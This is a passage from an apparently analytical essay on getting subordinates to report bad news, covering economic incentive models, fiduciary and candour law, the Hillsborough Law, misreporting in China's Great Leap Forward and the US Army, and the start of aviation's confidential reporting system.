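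Now suppose he can tell what the director thinks nine times out of ten, perhaps from the questions she asks. He can then earn the bonus 90% of the time by repeating her view, without investigating anything. Even if he has already investigated and found the opposite, agreeing with her still earns him the bonus about 85% of the time. His reports are now right only 66% of the time, so she would do better to trust her own hunch and save the bonus.

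Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to drop incentive contracts so that workers remain honest, much like the flat-pay contract in the table. He also expected the desire to conform to make decisions more centralised. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000), Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute that firms have to choose between effort and honesty. They show that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both.

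Instead of rewarding the manager for agreeing with her, the director could ask him how likely it is that she believes the project is late, and pay him for accurate probabilities. If he senses that she thinks it is late, his honest answer is 94% when his own investigation agrees and 85% when it doesn't, so she can work out what he found. This requires each of them to know how reliable the other's judgement is, which few directors and managers do. If Ewerhart and Schmitz are right, yes-men are caused by badly designed contracts rather than by incentive pay itself, but simple contracts that reward agreement are much easier to write.

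There is some experimental evidence that managers reward agreement. *The Gravitational Pull towards Groupthink* (2012), a Club Troppo blog post, quotes the abstract of an experiment in which managers saw workers' performance and opinions before assigning them unequal payoffs. Managers rewarded workers who shared their opinions, and did so even more when the workers could not change their opinions to please them. So managers may favour people who agree with them even if they can recognise flattery. They gave performance more weight when their own pay depended on it and when they had a less noisy measure of it.

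Prendergast and Topel warn in *Favoritism in Organizations* that one obvious remedy, having someone higher up check supervisors' judgements, can itself create yes-men. They expect firms to make pay less sensitive to performance and to allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules.

Incentive pay may also damage honesty that a principal could have had without paying for it. Hafalir and Menzies (2022) model agents who are averse to lying. If the aversion is strong enough, the principal can offer the ideal contract and rely on the agent's word. They suggest that widespread incentive contracts could start a vicious circle by signalling that people are untrustworthy, which makes lying easier. This is a theoretical possibility, not a finding about actual firms, but it gives a director with an honest manager a reason to hesitate before paying him for warnings.

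### Paying someone to look for trouble

In Levitt and Snyder's model the agent receives bad news whether he wants it or not, but many faults come to light only if somebody tests for them. Kuvalekar and Ravi (2018), in *When and How to Reward Bad News*, study an agent who divides his time between looking for proof that a project works and proof that it doesn't. Any proof he finds is public, so he can't hide it, but he can choose not to look. The principal pays for the search and can fire him at any time. She promises in advance what he will receive for each kind of proof.

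Suppose an engineer values keeping his job indefinitely at £100,000, and would lose it if he proved that the project had a fatal flaw. A £60,000 reward for finding the flaw doesn't change his behaviour. He still looks only for success until the principal's confidence is so low that she is about to fire him. Then he spends some of his time looking for flaws, because her confidence rises when he looks for one and finds nothing. He divides his time between the two searches so that her confidence stays just high enough for him to keep his job.

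The £60,000 is therefore wasted, and she should offer either nothing or the full £100,000. Going higher is also wasteful, because if the rewards for both kinds of proof exceed what the job is worth, she can lower them together without changing how he divides his time. Kuvalekar and Ravi conclude that the principal should pay either nothing for bad news or as much as she pays for good news.

Whether the principal should pay for bad news depends on the project. Paying is best when tests for flaws work quickly enough and the search is expensive, while paying nothing is best when the search for success is sufficiently informative. In intermediate cases, it can be right to reward bad news on a promising project but not on an unpromising one, and never the reverse, because bad news is most likely on an unpromising project and the principal would have to pay the reward most often there. Kuvalekar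 and Ravi see the "bug bounties" that software companies pay for finding faults as consistent with their account, because software faults are relatively easy to find.

Equal rewards seem to contradict the example above, where a warning earned only about a third as much as success. The rewards differ because the agents give up different things. Levitt and Snyder's manager already knows that his project is in trouble, so he loses only a poor chance of a bonus by speaking up, while the engineer loses a secure job. A director who suspects that her manager is withholding test results can therefore offer a modest payment, but she may need to offer much more if she suspects that he is avoiding the tests.

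She could easily confuse the two, because a manager who never runs the tests can still have a perfect disclosure rate.

With equal rewards, the engineer doesn't care how he divides his time, and Kuvalekar and Ravi focus on the equilibrium in which he does what suits the principal. Levitt and Snyder's free warnings have the same weakness, although here small premiums on both rewards would give him a reason to look where she wants. Kuvalekar and Ravi also find that the principal can be better off if she can't see how he spends his time. If she can't see this and doesn't reward bad news, he can't keep his job by making a show of looking for flaws, so he searches for success until she fires him.

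### Whether the payment invites failure

A manager who is paid for reporting bad news might cause a failure in order to collect. To prevent this, success must always pay more in Levitt and Snyder's model. Under the contract with the 0.36 cutoff, an agent who works hard expects 2.41 after subtracting the cost of his effort, while one who wrecked the project on purpose and then reported it would collect 1.53. Researchers Hector Chade and Jeroen Swinkels similarly recommend rewarding success on risky projects handsomely and being lenient when such projects fail, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is Your Team Playing It Too Safe?* (2024). Developers who reward AI models in training for admitting failure also have to reward success more.

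The amounts matter as well as the order. If the principal doubled the payment for a warning to 3.06 and left the payment for success at 4.26, the agent would give up on every project with less than a 72% chance of success. High effort would raise his expected pay by only 0.14, so he would stop working hard. The principal could then receive many honest warnings about projects that failed because her payments for warnings had discouraged effort.

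The reply also assumes that the manager has only one project. Suppose a project takes a year to finish, but he can abandon it after two months and start another. Six warnings a year would earn him 9.18, more than the 2.41 he could expect from working hard on one project to the end. The company could limit how many warnings it pays for, but a manager with several genuine failures would then have a reason to hide the later ones.

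The reply also doesn't cover a manager with something to gain outside the contract, such as a transfer to a project he prefers. He might invent bad news, and if the director then cancelled the project, she would have no outcome to check his story against. Kuvalekar and Ravi acknowledge that agents may fabricate bad news or sabotage projects, but leave both out of their model.

Some companies already reward failure with ceremonies and token prizes. Supercell, a mobile game company, opens champagne for each failure. *Celebrating Failure* (Sabel, Gerstel and Wöhrmann) tested such awards online with 264 people who played project managers. Each participant chose between a safer project and a riskier one with a higher expected return. They later learned that their project was doing badly and that they could expect to earn more by switching to another. Some could win an award for choosing the riskier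 project and stopping it once it was failing. The award was worth only 10 cents, and the researchers adjusted the other payments so that stopping paid the same with or without it.

The award raised the share who chose the riskier project from 47% to 73% or 74%, depending on the award's wording. Those who had chosen that project then rated whether to continue it, from 0 (definitely stop) to 100 (definitely continue). The average rating was 62.7 without an award and 44.0 with an award that emphasised stopping failing projects. With an award that emphasised taking risks, it was 53.2, which wasn't significantly different from the average without an award. A company that wants its managers to stop failing projects in time should therefore praise them for doing so rather than for taking risks.

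The experiment doesn't show that awards make people disclose bad news, because the researchers told everyone that the project was failing. The comparison of ratings also covers only the 165 people who had chosen the riskier project, and the awards had influenced who chose it. Because stopping was always the better choice, the experiment also couldn't test whether awards lead managers to abandon good projects, a question that Sabel and colleagues leave to future research.

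A company could find out by using Levitt and Snyder's lottery to let a few randomly chosen abandoned projects run to the end. In the example with the 0.36 cutoff, about 24% of them should succeed. If half did, the managers would be giving up too soon or inventing some of their bad news.

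## The view that agents need a duty to report

A principal can pay an agent for each warning, or she can require warnings and punish him for keeping quiet. Requiring them costs her little as long as he complies. But the penalty for concealing a setback must be added to any penalty for the setback itself. If a director would dismiss her manager for a failed trial anyway, threatening to dismiss him for hiding it gives him no additional reason to report it.

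### Merchants' agents in Babylon

Rules of this kind are nearly four thousand years old. In the Babylonian laws presented by Horne, Johns and King in *Code of Hammurabi, c. 1780 BCE*, sections 100 to 107 cover merchants who entrusted silver or goods to travelling agents. The agent had to record what he received and settle the account when he came home. If he lost money in trade, he still owed the merchant the capital. If an enemy robbed him on the road, he could swear an oath that this had happened and owed nothing.

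The oath was the weak point, because an agent who had traded badly in a distant town had a strong incentive to blame robbers. Unless a witness turned up, the merchant could rely only on the agent's fear of the gods to prevent a lie.

The code penalized lies that somebody could disprove. An agent who denied having received the merchant's silver had to pay three times the sum if the merchant proved otherwise before witnesses. A merchant who falsely denied that the agent had repaid him owed six times the sum. An agent who owed ten shekels would pay ten if he was honest. If he denied the debt, he would pay thirty if the merchant proved it and nothing if the merchant could not. Denial would therefore cost him more on average only if the merchant could prove more than one such debt in three.

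### The modern duty to inform

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under her control. A fiduciary must put the principal's interests before his own.

Section 8.11 of the Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that he knows, has reason to know or should know, if he has reason to think that she would want them or if they are material to his duties. She can narrow this duty by telling him what she doesn't want to hear. He also doesn't have to pass on facts if doing so would breach a superior duty to someone else, such as a duty to keep another client's information confidential.

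Under this rule, the warehouse manager would have to report the failed trial whether or not the director asked. The words "should know" also matter, because a duty that covered only what he actually knew would give him a reason never to run the trial.

LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals* lists damages as a remedy when an agent breaches a duty. Damages compensate the principal for losses caused by the agent's silence, such as the extra rent she paid because she extended her lease too late. That sum may be much smaller or larger than the penalty that would have made the agent speak up.

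### Whether an agent must report his own wrongdoing

Courts have found it harder to decide whether an agent must report his own wrongdoing. The leading English case is *Bell v Lever Bros Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided in 1931. Lever Brothers owned almost all of the Niger Company, which traded in West African products. In 1923 it hired Ernest Bell and Walter Snelling to rescue the company from heavy losses. While running the company, the two men secretly traded in cocoa on their own account and made £1,360. Lever later ended their contracts early and paid them £50,000 in compensation. It then learned of the cocoa deals, for which it could have dismissed them without paying anything, and sued to recover the money.

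The Lords decided by three to two that Bell and Snelling could keep their compensation. Lord Atkin asked whether a servant who has stolen also has a duty to confess the theft, and thought that the ordinary understanding of employment included no such duty. The jury had found that the two men didn't have the cocoa deals in mind when they negotiated the compensation, so there was no deliberate fraud at that stage. The Niger Company received the £1,360 and £5 in damages.

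Later cases added an odd exception. Ho and Lee's *A Director's Duty to Confess* describes *Sybron v Rochem*, in which a senior executive had to send monthly reports on the region he supervised. The court held him liable for not reporting his subordinates' misconduct, even though a truthful report would have revealed that he had conspired with them. A manager must therefore disclose his own misconduct if his subordinates took part, but not if he acted alone.

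In *Item Software v Fassihi* (2004), the Court of Appeal went further for company directors. Item Software was renegotiating a contract to distribute another company's products. Its sales director, Fassihi, urged his managing director to take a hard line while secretly trying to win the contract for himself. The negotiations failed, and neither Item Software nor Fassihi got the contract.

The trial judge found that Fassihi's advice hadn't caused the loss of the contract, because the managing director would have been stubborn anyway. But if the managing director had learned what Fassihi was doing, the judge found, the shock would have led him to accept the other side's terms. Fassihi was therefore liable for the lost contract because of his silence rather than the scheme itself. This is a clear example of the value of early warning, since the news would have changed the principal's decision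 while he could still make it.

Lady Justice Arden based the result on a director's duty to act in what he in good faith considers the company's best interests. Fassihi couldn't reasonably have thought that the company was better off not knowing. Ho and Lee read the decision as requiring a director to confess only when he believes that the company ought to know, although a court can infer that belief from the facts. An Australian court rejected the decision two years later, reasoning that fiduciary duties forbid certain acts but don't require any. English courts have continued to use the decision. In a 2007 case published by the National Archives, the court held an employee liable for bidding for a contract in breach of his duty to his employer, and separately liable for not disclosing the bid.

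A duty that depends on belief seems to excuse an agent who sincerely thinks his principal is better off not knowing. The UK Supreme Court narrowed this excuse in July 2026. A company's board had entrusted its chairman, Francesco Costa, with selling the business by the end of 2019. According to Littleton Chambers (2026), he thought waiting would bring a better price, but he misled the board about progress instead of arguing openly for a delay. Solicitors Journal's *Saxon Woods v Costa* reports the court's holding that good faith governs a director's conduct as well as his beliefs. The ruling helps less with a director who merely says nothing, because Costa had actively misled his colleagues.

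American lawyers have a stricter rule. In Formal Opinion 481 (2018), the American Bar Association's ethics committee concluded that a lawyer must tell a current client about any material error the lawyer makes. An error is material if a disinterested lawyer would expect it to harm the client, or to make a reasonable client consider leaving even if it did no harm. Missing the deadline for filing a claim is material, unlike a typing mistake. The duty doesn't extend to former clients, so a lawyer who discovers his mistake after the case has closed can stay silent under these rules.

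The warehouse manager is an employee, not a director. Under *Bell* and *Sybron*, he would probably have to report the failed trial, because progress reports are part of his job, but not that he had signed a false certificate while acting alone. English law is therefore weakest on agents' own misconduct, which is also what they are most likely to hide. Employers can close the gap by writing a duty to report one's own misconduct into the contract, but this will help only if breaking that duty carries an extra penalty.

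### How large the penalty must be

Let *L* be what the agent loses if the principal learns of the setback, *q* the chance that she discovers it despite his concealment, and *S* the extra penalty for concealing it. If he reports, he loses *L* for certain. If he conceals, he loses *L* + *S* with probability *q* and otherwise nothing. Reporting is the better choice if *L* is no more than *q*(*L* + *S*), which means that

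*S* ≥ *L*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

| Chance of discovery (*q*) | Smallest sufficient penalty (*S*) | If *L* is £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19*L* | £380,000 |
| 0.1 | 9*L* | £180,000 |
| 0.25 | 3*L* | £60,000 |
| 0.5 | *L* | £20,000 |
| 0.9 | *L*/9 | about £2,200 |

A duty to report therefore works best for news that will come out anyway. If the warehouse misses its opening date, the director will certainly notice in December. If the manager sees a 10% chance that a good October will rescue the schedule, *q* is 0.9, and a penalty of about £2,200 is enough to make the manager report the problem in September. A false test certificate that only one inspection in twenty would uncover would require a penalty of £380,000, which no employer could collect from a warehouse manager.

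The formula holds only if the principal can prove concealment whenever the setback surfaces. Often she can't, because the agent says that he didn't know either. If she can prove his knowledge in only a fraction *k* of the cases that surface, the penalty has to be *L*(1 − *q*)/(*qk*). When *q* is 0.5, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.2 raises the penalty from *L* to 5*L*. A dated log of the trial run raises *k*, so it is valuable even if the director doesn't see it until December.

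When these conditions hold, a duty can be much cheaper than buying warnings. In the earlier example from Levitt and Snyder's model, a principal who cancelled every project below 0.5 paid 6 for success and 3 for a warning, and kept 8.25. If she can prove what the agent knew after any unannounced failure, and penalise him if he hid a chance below 0.5, she pays nothing for warnings. An agent at exactly 0.5 who stays silent is equally likely to get the bonus or the penalty, so a penalty equal to the bonus is enough to make him speak. A bonus of 2.4 is now enough to make him work hard, because a lazy agent is no longer paid for warnings. His average pay falls to 1.40 and she keeps 11.10.

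However, the penalty would push the agent's pay below the minimum wage, which the model's assumptions rule out, so a duty to report has to rely on sanctions that an ordinary employment contract can't provide, such as prosecution or disqualification from a profession.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed lowering the penalty for those who confess instead of raising it for those who conceal. Suppose the fine for an illegal discharge is £10,000 and inspectors catch one in ten, so the expected penalty is £1,000. If the regulator charges £1,000, or a few pounds less, to companies that report themselves, they will confess. Discharging still costs what it did before, so companies have the same reason to avoid it. The regulator saves the cost of tracking down those that confessed, and companies that dislike risk prefer a certain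 £1,000 penalty to a one-in-ten chance of paying £10,000.

The size of the discount matters. If companies that confessed paid only £200, they would report every discharge, but they would also discharge more often. Complete immunity, which supporters of protected reporting sometimes propose, carries the greatest risk of this kind when the setback was the agent's fault. When the setback was bad luck, there is no misconduct to deter, and a principal who could tell the two apart could let the agent report it without penalty.

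Heavy penalties can also make agents report too much. Suppose writing up an item takes the manager £50 worth of trouble, and omitting a setback carries a £180,000 penalty with a one-in-ten chance of discovery. He will then report anything with more than about a 0.3% chance of counting as a setback. The director receives forty pages on Friday, with the software trial on page 31. The American Bar Association reduces this over-reporting by limiting its duty to material errors, but the lawyer must still judge what is material. The Restatement's duty is wider because it also covers facts that the agent has reason to think the principal would want. Under that duty, the director would have to tell her manager what to leave out.

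An agent can also avoid a duty to report by choosing not to find out. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that companies have less reason to investigate their products if they must disclose whatever they find. A company free to keep quiet can test a product, publish a good result and withhold a bad one. The law tries to prevent this avoidance by also covering what an agent "should know", but the director would have to show that a competent manager would have run the trial by September, which is harder than showing that the manager hid the log.

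### What silence means under a threat of penalties

A penalty for concealment also changes what a principal should infer when she hears nothing. Marinovic and Varas model a company whose value starts high and may drop at any moment. Only the manager sees a drop when it happens. He can reveal it for free, but proving that the company is still healthy costs money. If he hides a drop, outside news may expose it, and he then pays a penalty. The share price equals investors' estimate of the probability that the company is healthy, and the manager wants to keep the price high.

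Unless the penalty for hiding a drop is very large, managers of failing companies will sometimes disclose it and sometimes not. If investors were sure that every manager would disclose a drop at once, they would take silence as proof of health, the price would jump to 1, and hiding the drop would be worth the risk.

Suppose the company's value drops permanently after a year on average, and outside news exposes a hidden drop after two years on average. Let the penalty be 1.2 times what a year at the top price is worth to the manager. His expected penalty for hiding a drop is then 0.6 a year, so he keeps quiet as long as the price is above 0.6. Investors know that a drop may have happened, so the price of a silent company slides from 1 to 0.6 in about seven months, and nobody discloses bad news during that time. Afterwards the price stays at 0.6 and managers of failing companies begin to disclose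 at random times, so a drop stays hidden for about another five months on average before the manager or outside news reveals it. If the penalty rises to 1.6, the quiet period shrinks to about three months and the average wait after it to about two and a half. If the penalty is 2 or more, managers disclose at once.

(These figures assume that proving good news is expensive enough for healthy companies not to bother.)

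In this model, investors treat silence as good news, the opposite of unraveling. They know that some failing companies report their problems, so they think better of companies that don't. Healthy companies can then save the cost of proving their health, so they may even prefer strict penalties. A director who enforced a duty to report could likewise find a Friday update that mentions no problems mildly reassuring, but she shouldn't take it as proof that there are none.

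If a failing company might recover, its managers wait longer to disclose the drop, because after a recovery they would never have to disclose it. A penalty that grows with the length of the delay helps. Marinovic and Varas find that companies facing such a penalty disclose after a fixed interval, which is shorter the more a company would lose by being caught instead of owning up.

They also consider who exposes concealment. Whistle-blowers who investigate for a reward will stop once every company is honest, which makes concealment safe again, so some concealment will remain however large the penalty is. In their model, whistle-blowers start investigating when the share of silent companies that are hiding bad news reaches the cost of investigating divided by the reward. If the cost is a tenth of the reward, that share is about a tenth. Doubling the penalty without raising the reward leaves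 the share unchanged, because whistle-blowers respond by investigating half as hard. A principal who wants fewer concealed failures should therefore lower the cost of investigating them or raise the reward for finding them.

Evidence from companies broadly fits the model. Marinovic and Varas cite research by Douglas Skinner, who found that managers volunteer earnings news early more often when it is a large disappointment, apparently to reduce the cost of lawsuits. Other researchers concluded that such disclosures provoke lawsuits. In the model, disclosures and lawsuits both become more likely as a company's stock price falls, so neither has to cause the other. Counting lawsuits therefore can't show how well the threat of being sued gets managers to disclose bad news.

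Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied self-reporting more directly in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), which examined an American programme that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations of environmental law. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement action, and if self-reporting brought immunity from prosecution. The penalty condition predicts both results, since recent enforcement suggests a higher *q* and immunity lowers *L*. But facilities that had recently faced enforcement may also have had more violations to report.

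### Candour duties in public services

England introduced a statutory duty of candour for health care providers in 2014, after an inquiry into serious failings at the Mid Staffordshire hospitals. When an unexpected incident during care causes significant harm, the provider must tell the patient or the family as soon as reasonably practicable, explain what it knows, apologise and follow up in writing. Failing to notify them is a criminal offence.

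The fine for the offence is small, at most £2,500. If disclosure would expose a hospital to a £100,000 claim, that fine would make reporting worthwhile only if the hospital thought it had at least a 97.6% chance of being found out. In the first prosecution, in 2020, a court fined University Hospitals Plymouth £1,600, or £12,565 with costs and a surcharge. Damage to a hospital's reputation and a regulator's power to restrict its services are more serious threats, and many staff would tell patients the truth without any threat.

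The duty's effect on the disclosure rate is very hard to establish. It began for all English NHS trusts at the same time, so none could serve as a comparison. Scotland introduced a similar duty in 2018 and Wales in 2023, so comparisons between countries are possible in principle. But calculating the disclosure rate requires a count of the incidents that hospitals knew about and didn't disclose, and hospitals that conceal incidents are unlikely to supply it. Counting notifications isn't enough, because they could rise through either more honesty or more accidents.

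One American programme suggests that candour may cost hospitals less than they fear. The University of Michigan Health System began to disclose errors to patients and offer compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. If disclosure really lowers *L*, a modest penalty would be enough. But the programme was voluntary, it combined disclosure with compensation, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan for other reasons.

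The British government now wants to impose a duty of candour across the public sector. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, or Hillsborough Law, is named after the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool football fans died. An independent inquiry found in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The Bill would require public authorities and officials to act with candour in inquiries and investigations, according to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*. It would make it an offence to breach that duty or to mislead the public. It would also cover some private contractors, such as a company whose faulty software had harmed the public.

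The Bill wasn't yet law in late October 2026. The House of Commons approved it unanimously on 14 July, after the government agreed to include the intelligence services, with a secure process for sensitive information. It passed its second reading in the House of Lords on 1 September, then went to committee for detailed examination. Weightmans' *Hillsborough Law* expected royal assent in late 2026 or early 2027. On 29 October, PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) called for closer examination.

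The Bill's candour offence mainly targets what officials tell investigators after something has gone wrong. An official who fears a later inquiry may speak up sooner, but the duty to assist begins only once there is an inquiry or investigation. The Bill also requires each authority to adopt a code of ethical conduct, which could cover everyday reports to superiors.

In *Hillsborough Law update*, Major reports that several peers doubted legislation alone would change how institutions behave under pressure. He argues that the duty will work only where staff record incidents as they happen. Major runs a company that sells incident-recording software, so he has an interest in this claim, but the penalty condition supports it. Without a record of who knew what, and when, an inquiry will rarely be able to prove concealment, and officials can foresee this.

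## The view that punishment makes subordinates hide bad news

The Hillsborough Law would punish officials for hiding a failure. Supporters of protected reporting think that officials hide failures mostly because they expect blame for the failures themselves, and that another rule won't help much while the blame remains. The penalty condition partly supports this view, because the less an agent loses by admitting a setback, the smaller the threat needed to make him admit it. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, cutting the warehouse manager's loss from £20,000 to £5,000 would cut the necessary threat from £60,000 to £15,000. If he lost nothing by admitting the setback, the director wouldn't need a threat at all.

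This argument assumes that blame is what keeps people quiet, and some of the best-known experiments on bad news had no blame in them.

### Reluctance when nobody is to blame

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had participants take a telephone message for a stranger who hadn't yet arrived. The caller wanted him to ring home about some news, which was good in some cases and bad in others. Participants were more likely to tell the stranger what kind of news it was when it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". They designed the experiment so that there was no obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*.

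The effect also appears when the messenger never meets the recipient. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Except in Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with favourable messages than with unfavourable ones, but only when the message was important. This is worse for a principal than if the effect were limited to unimportant messages, because she most needs to hear the important bad news.

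Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. An experiment with 165 pairs of women, *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), was consistent with the idea that messengers worry about how they will look. A later one with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, was consistent with a private fear of distressing the recipient. If the second explanation is right, the manager would still dislike upsetting the director even if she promised him complete immunity. But the participants were carrying news about somebody else's affairs, so the experiments can't show how much more reluctant they would have been to report their own failures.

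### Status reports on failing software

Mark Keil, who studies information systems, has spent many years working with various colleagues to study people who do have something to lose. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) ran an experiment about a troubled software project, varying how much damage would follow if nobody reported the trouble. Participants who felt more responsible for reporting were less reluctant to do it. But when other researchers repeated the experiment almost exactly, the people who felt most responsible were more reluctant to tell a superior in their chain of command. It is therefore doubtful that a sense of duty can substitute for safety from punishment.

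Keil and two colleagues tested blame more directly in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, a role-playing experiment in the United States and South Korea. American participants were more willing to report the bad news when they had an opportunity to shift the blame for the project's problems, but the effect among Koreans was not statistically significant. The blame theory predicts the American result, though people in a role-play only say what they would do and risk nothing by saying it.

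Outside the laboratory, Snow and colleagues found that more than 60% of the status reports they examined were biased, generally toward optimism, according to *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management*. Some of these reports may have exaggerated the progress of projects that were going reasonably well, so the figure doesn't measure how often managers disclose bad news.

In 2014 Keil and his co-authors reviewed 14 of their own studies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Compensate For Overoptimistic Project Leaders* reports their observation that complex projects "fail one day at a time", usually after many warning signs. Two of their findings, summarised in CBIA's *Are 'Yes Men' Killing Your Company's Projects?*, bear on punishment. First, the more powerful subordinates think a project leader is, the less inclined they are to report accurately, so putting a senior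 executive in charge can make reports less accurate. Second, staff in some projects tried to thwart the auditors who questioned them. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and pressed harder, and the misreporting increased.

### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

China in the late 1950s is an extreme example. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise agricultural and industrial output very quickly. He had already made it dangerous to urge caution. In the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957–58, the Communist Party branded nearly half a million people as enemies, many of them only for criticising its policies after Mao had invited them to. He also forced senior colleagues who favoured slower growth to confess their mistakes, and several provincial leaders lost their posts for doubting him.

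Local officials then competed to report record harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that officials in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare on 8 June 1958, and that officials in Qinghai were claiming 64 by late September. The highest claimed rice yield rose from 24 tonnes per hectare in July to about 450 in September. All 22 provinces for which the paper has figures overstated their 1958 output. Shandong exaggerated the most, by 308%, Sichuan by 100%, and Jilin the least, by 13%.

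These reports flattered Mao, but they also increased the state's demands for grain, which were based on expected output. Suppose a county grows 100 tonnes and must hand over 30% of its harvest. If its officials report 200 tonnes, the county owes 60 tonnes, and the villagers are left with 40 instead of 70. Officials could not admit the shortfall without admitting that they had lied, so many accused farmers of hiding grain and searched their homes.

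Leaders in Beijing knew that the figures were inflated and tried to allow for it. In November 1958 the vice-premier responsible for agriculture told Mao that the harvest, after discounting for local exaggeration, would be 425 million tonnes, and at least 375 million in the worst case. Later calculations put it at 200 million. Unlike the receiver in Kartik's model, Beijing didn't know how much exaggeration to expect, so even its corrected estimate was about twice the later figure. Believing it had a surplus, the government reduced the area sown with grain by about 10% in 1959 and exported 4.16 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s and 1960s. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died in the famine that year and 10 million in 1960.

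It is hard to establish who knew what, so Fan and colleagues inferred it from two decisions made at different levels of government. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials, from 1958, decided how much of the grain they had collected went back to the villages. By 1959 officials in the worst-hit provinces were returning more grain, so they evidently knew about the famine. Beijing didn't take less from those provinces until 1961. It had reduced its demands on flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956, which suggests it could respond when it had the information.

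The inference about Beijing assumes that Mao would have acted if he had known, and some historians reject that assumption. Frank Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports about the countryside, knew of the horror and demanded still more grain. *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (Zhou, 2016) concludes from the archives that the failure was quickly evident and that officials deliberately ignored it. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (Meng, Qian and Yared) puts more weight on the planning system, in which the government can't easily collect new information or respond to it.

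Fan and colleagues describe an episode that fits parts of all these views. A few local officials reported grain shortages to Beijing in 1959, and Beijing told them to find solutions themselves. A few months later they reported that the problem was under control, although the famine had got worse. There is strong evidence that provincial officials knew more than they reported, but much weaker evidence that honest reports would have ended the famine in 1959.

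*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) comes closest to testing whether punishment caused the false reports. It compares 1,389 counties by the number of people purged in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. Officials in counties with more victims were more likely to exaggerate their harvests, and exaggerated them by more. Moving from a lightly purged county (55 victims) to a heavily purged one (226) raised by 11 percentage points the probability that the state left the county with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person for the year, roughly the subsistence level. It also raised the death rate in an average famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand.

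Heavily purged counties might have differed in other ways, so He and Wu also compared counties that happened to come under Communist control slightly earlier or later in the civil war. The counties that came under control later had more purge victims and more famine deaths. The local histories they used for their figures often omit or understate political violence, but unless these omissions and understatements were selective, they would tend to hide the effect.

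The case that officials lied for promotion is weaker. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) reported that provinces governed by alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who had more to gain from promotion, handed over about 3% more grain than those governed by full members. In 2023 its journal, the American Political Science Review, warned that the paper may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) found a larger difference among officials ranked close to the dividing line between alternate and full membership, but differences in grain collection don't show who lied about the harvest.

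The targets themselves also did harm. Beijing assigned most counties a yield target based on their location, and all the targets seem to have been unrealistically high. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) uses the boundaries where the target changed to estimate its effect, and finds that an increase of one standard deviation in the target led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960. When nobody can meet a target, a hard-working official who reports truthfully looks like a failure or a dissenter. He looks even worse if his colleagues lie, and he can't rely on them not to.

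### Compliance reports in the US Army

US Army officers have also had to report on targets they couldn't meet, though they face nothing like a Maoist purge. A 2002 Army War College study found that units had 297 days of mandatory training to fit into 256 available days. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes how officers respond to such demands. According to Army Times, scores of serving officers anonymously told Wong and Gerras, both former officers, about dishonest training records, incomplete inventories and falsified medical reports. In one account, a squad's quickest soldier took the same online course nine times to get a certificate for each of his comrades. Wong and Gerras heard about many of the same practices in combat zones.

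On those figures no unit could have done all its training, so every report of full compliance was false, however honest the commander usually was. The Army's leaders could have worked this out without reading any reports, but they couldn't tell which 41 days' worth of training each unit had skipped, because the false reports hid it.

Wong and Gerras conclude that the Army encourages and approves much of the dishonesty. The Army therefore differs from China, where superiors wanted to believe the numbers. Many senior officers had presumably signed similar forms when they were junior, and could guess that the forms were unreliable. Immunity for a captain who confessed would achieve little here, because his unit would still be the only one on the list without full marks. The Army would do better to cut the requirements, or to let commanders report that they had met 85% of them and say which they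 had left out.

The study can't establish how common the lying is, because it relies on anecdotes from officers who agreed to talk. But it shows that the practice is familiar in many parts of the Army.

### How aviation protects people who report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

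The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had the space agency NASA, which can't punish them, run the programme. Under this Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who makes or sees a mistake writes to NASA, whose analysts may phone for details. The analysts then remove the pilot's name from the report and return the part of the form with the name on it, stamped with the date, as a receipt.

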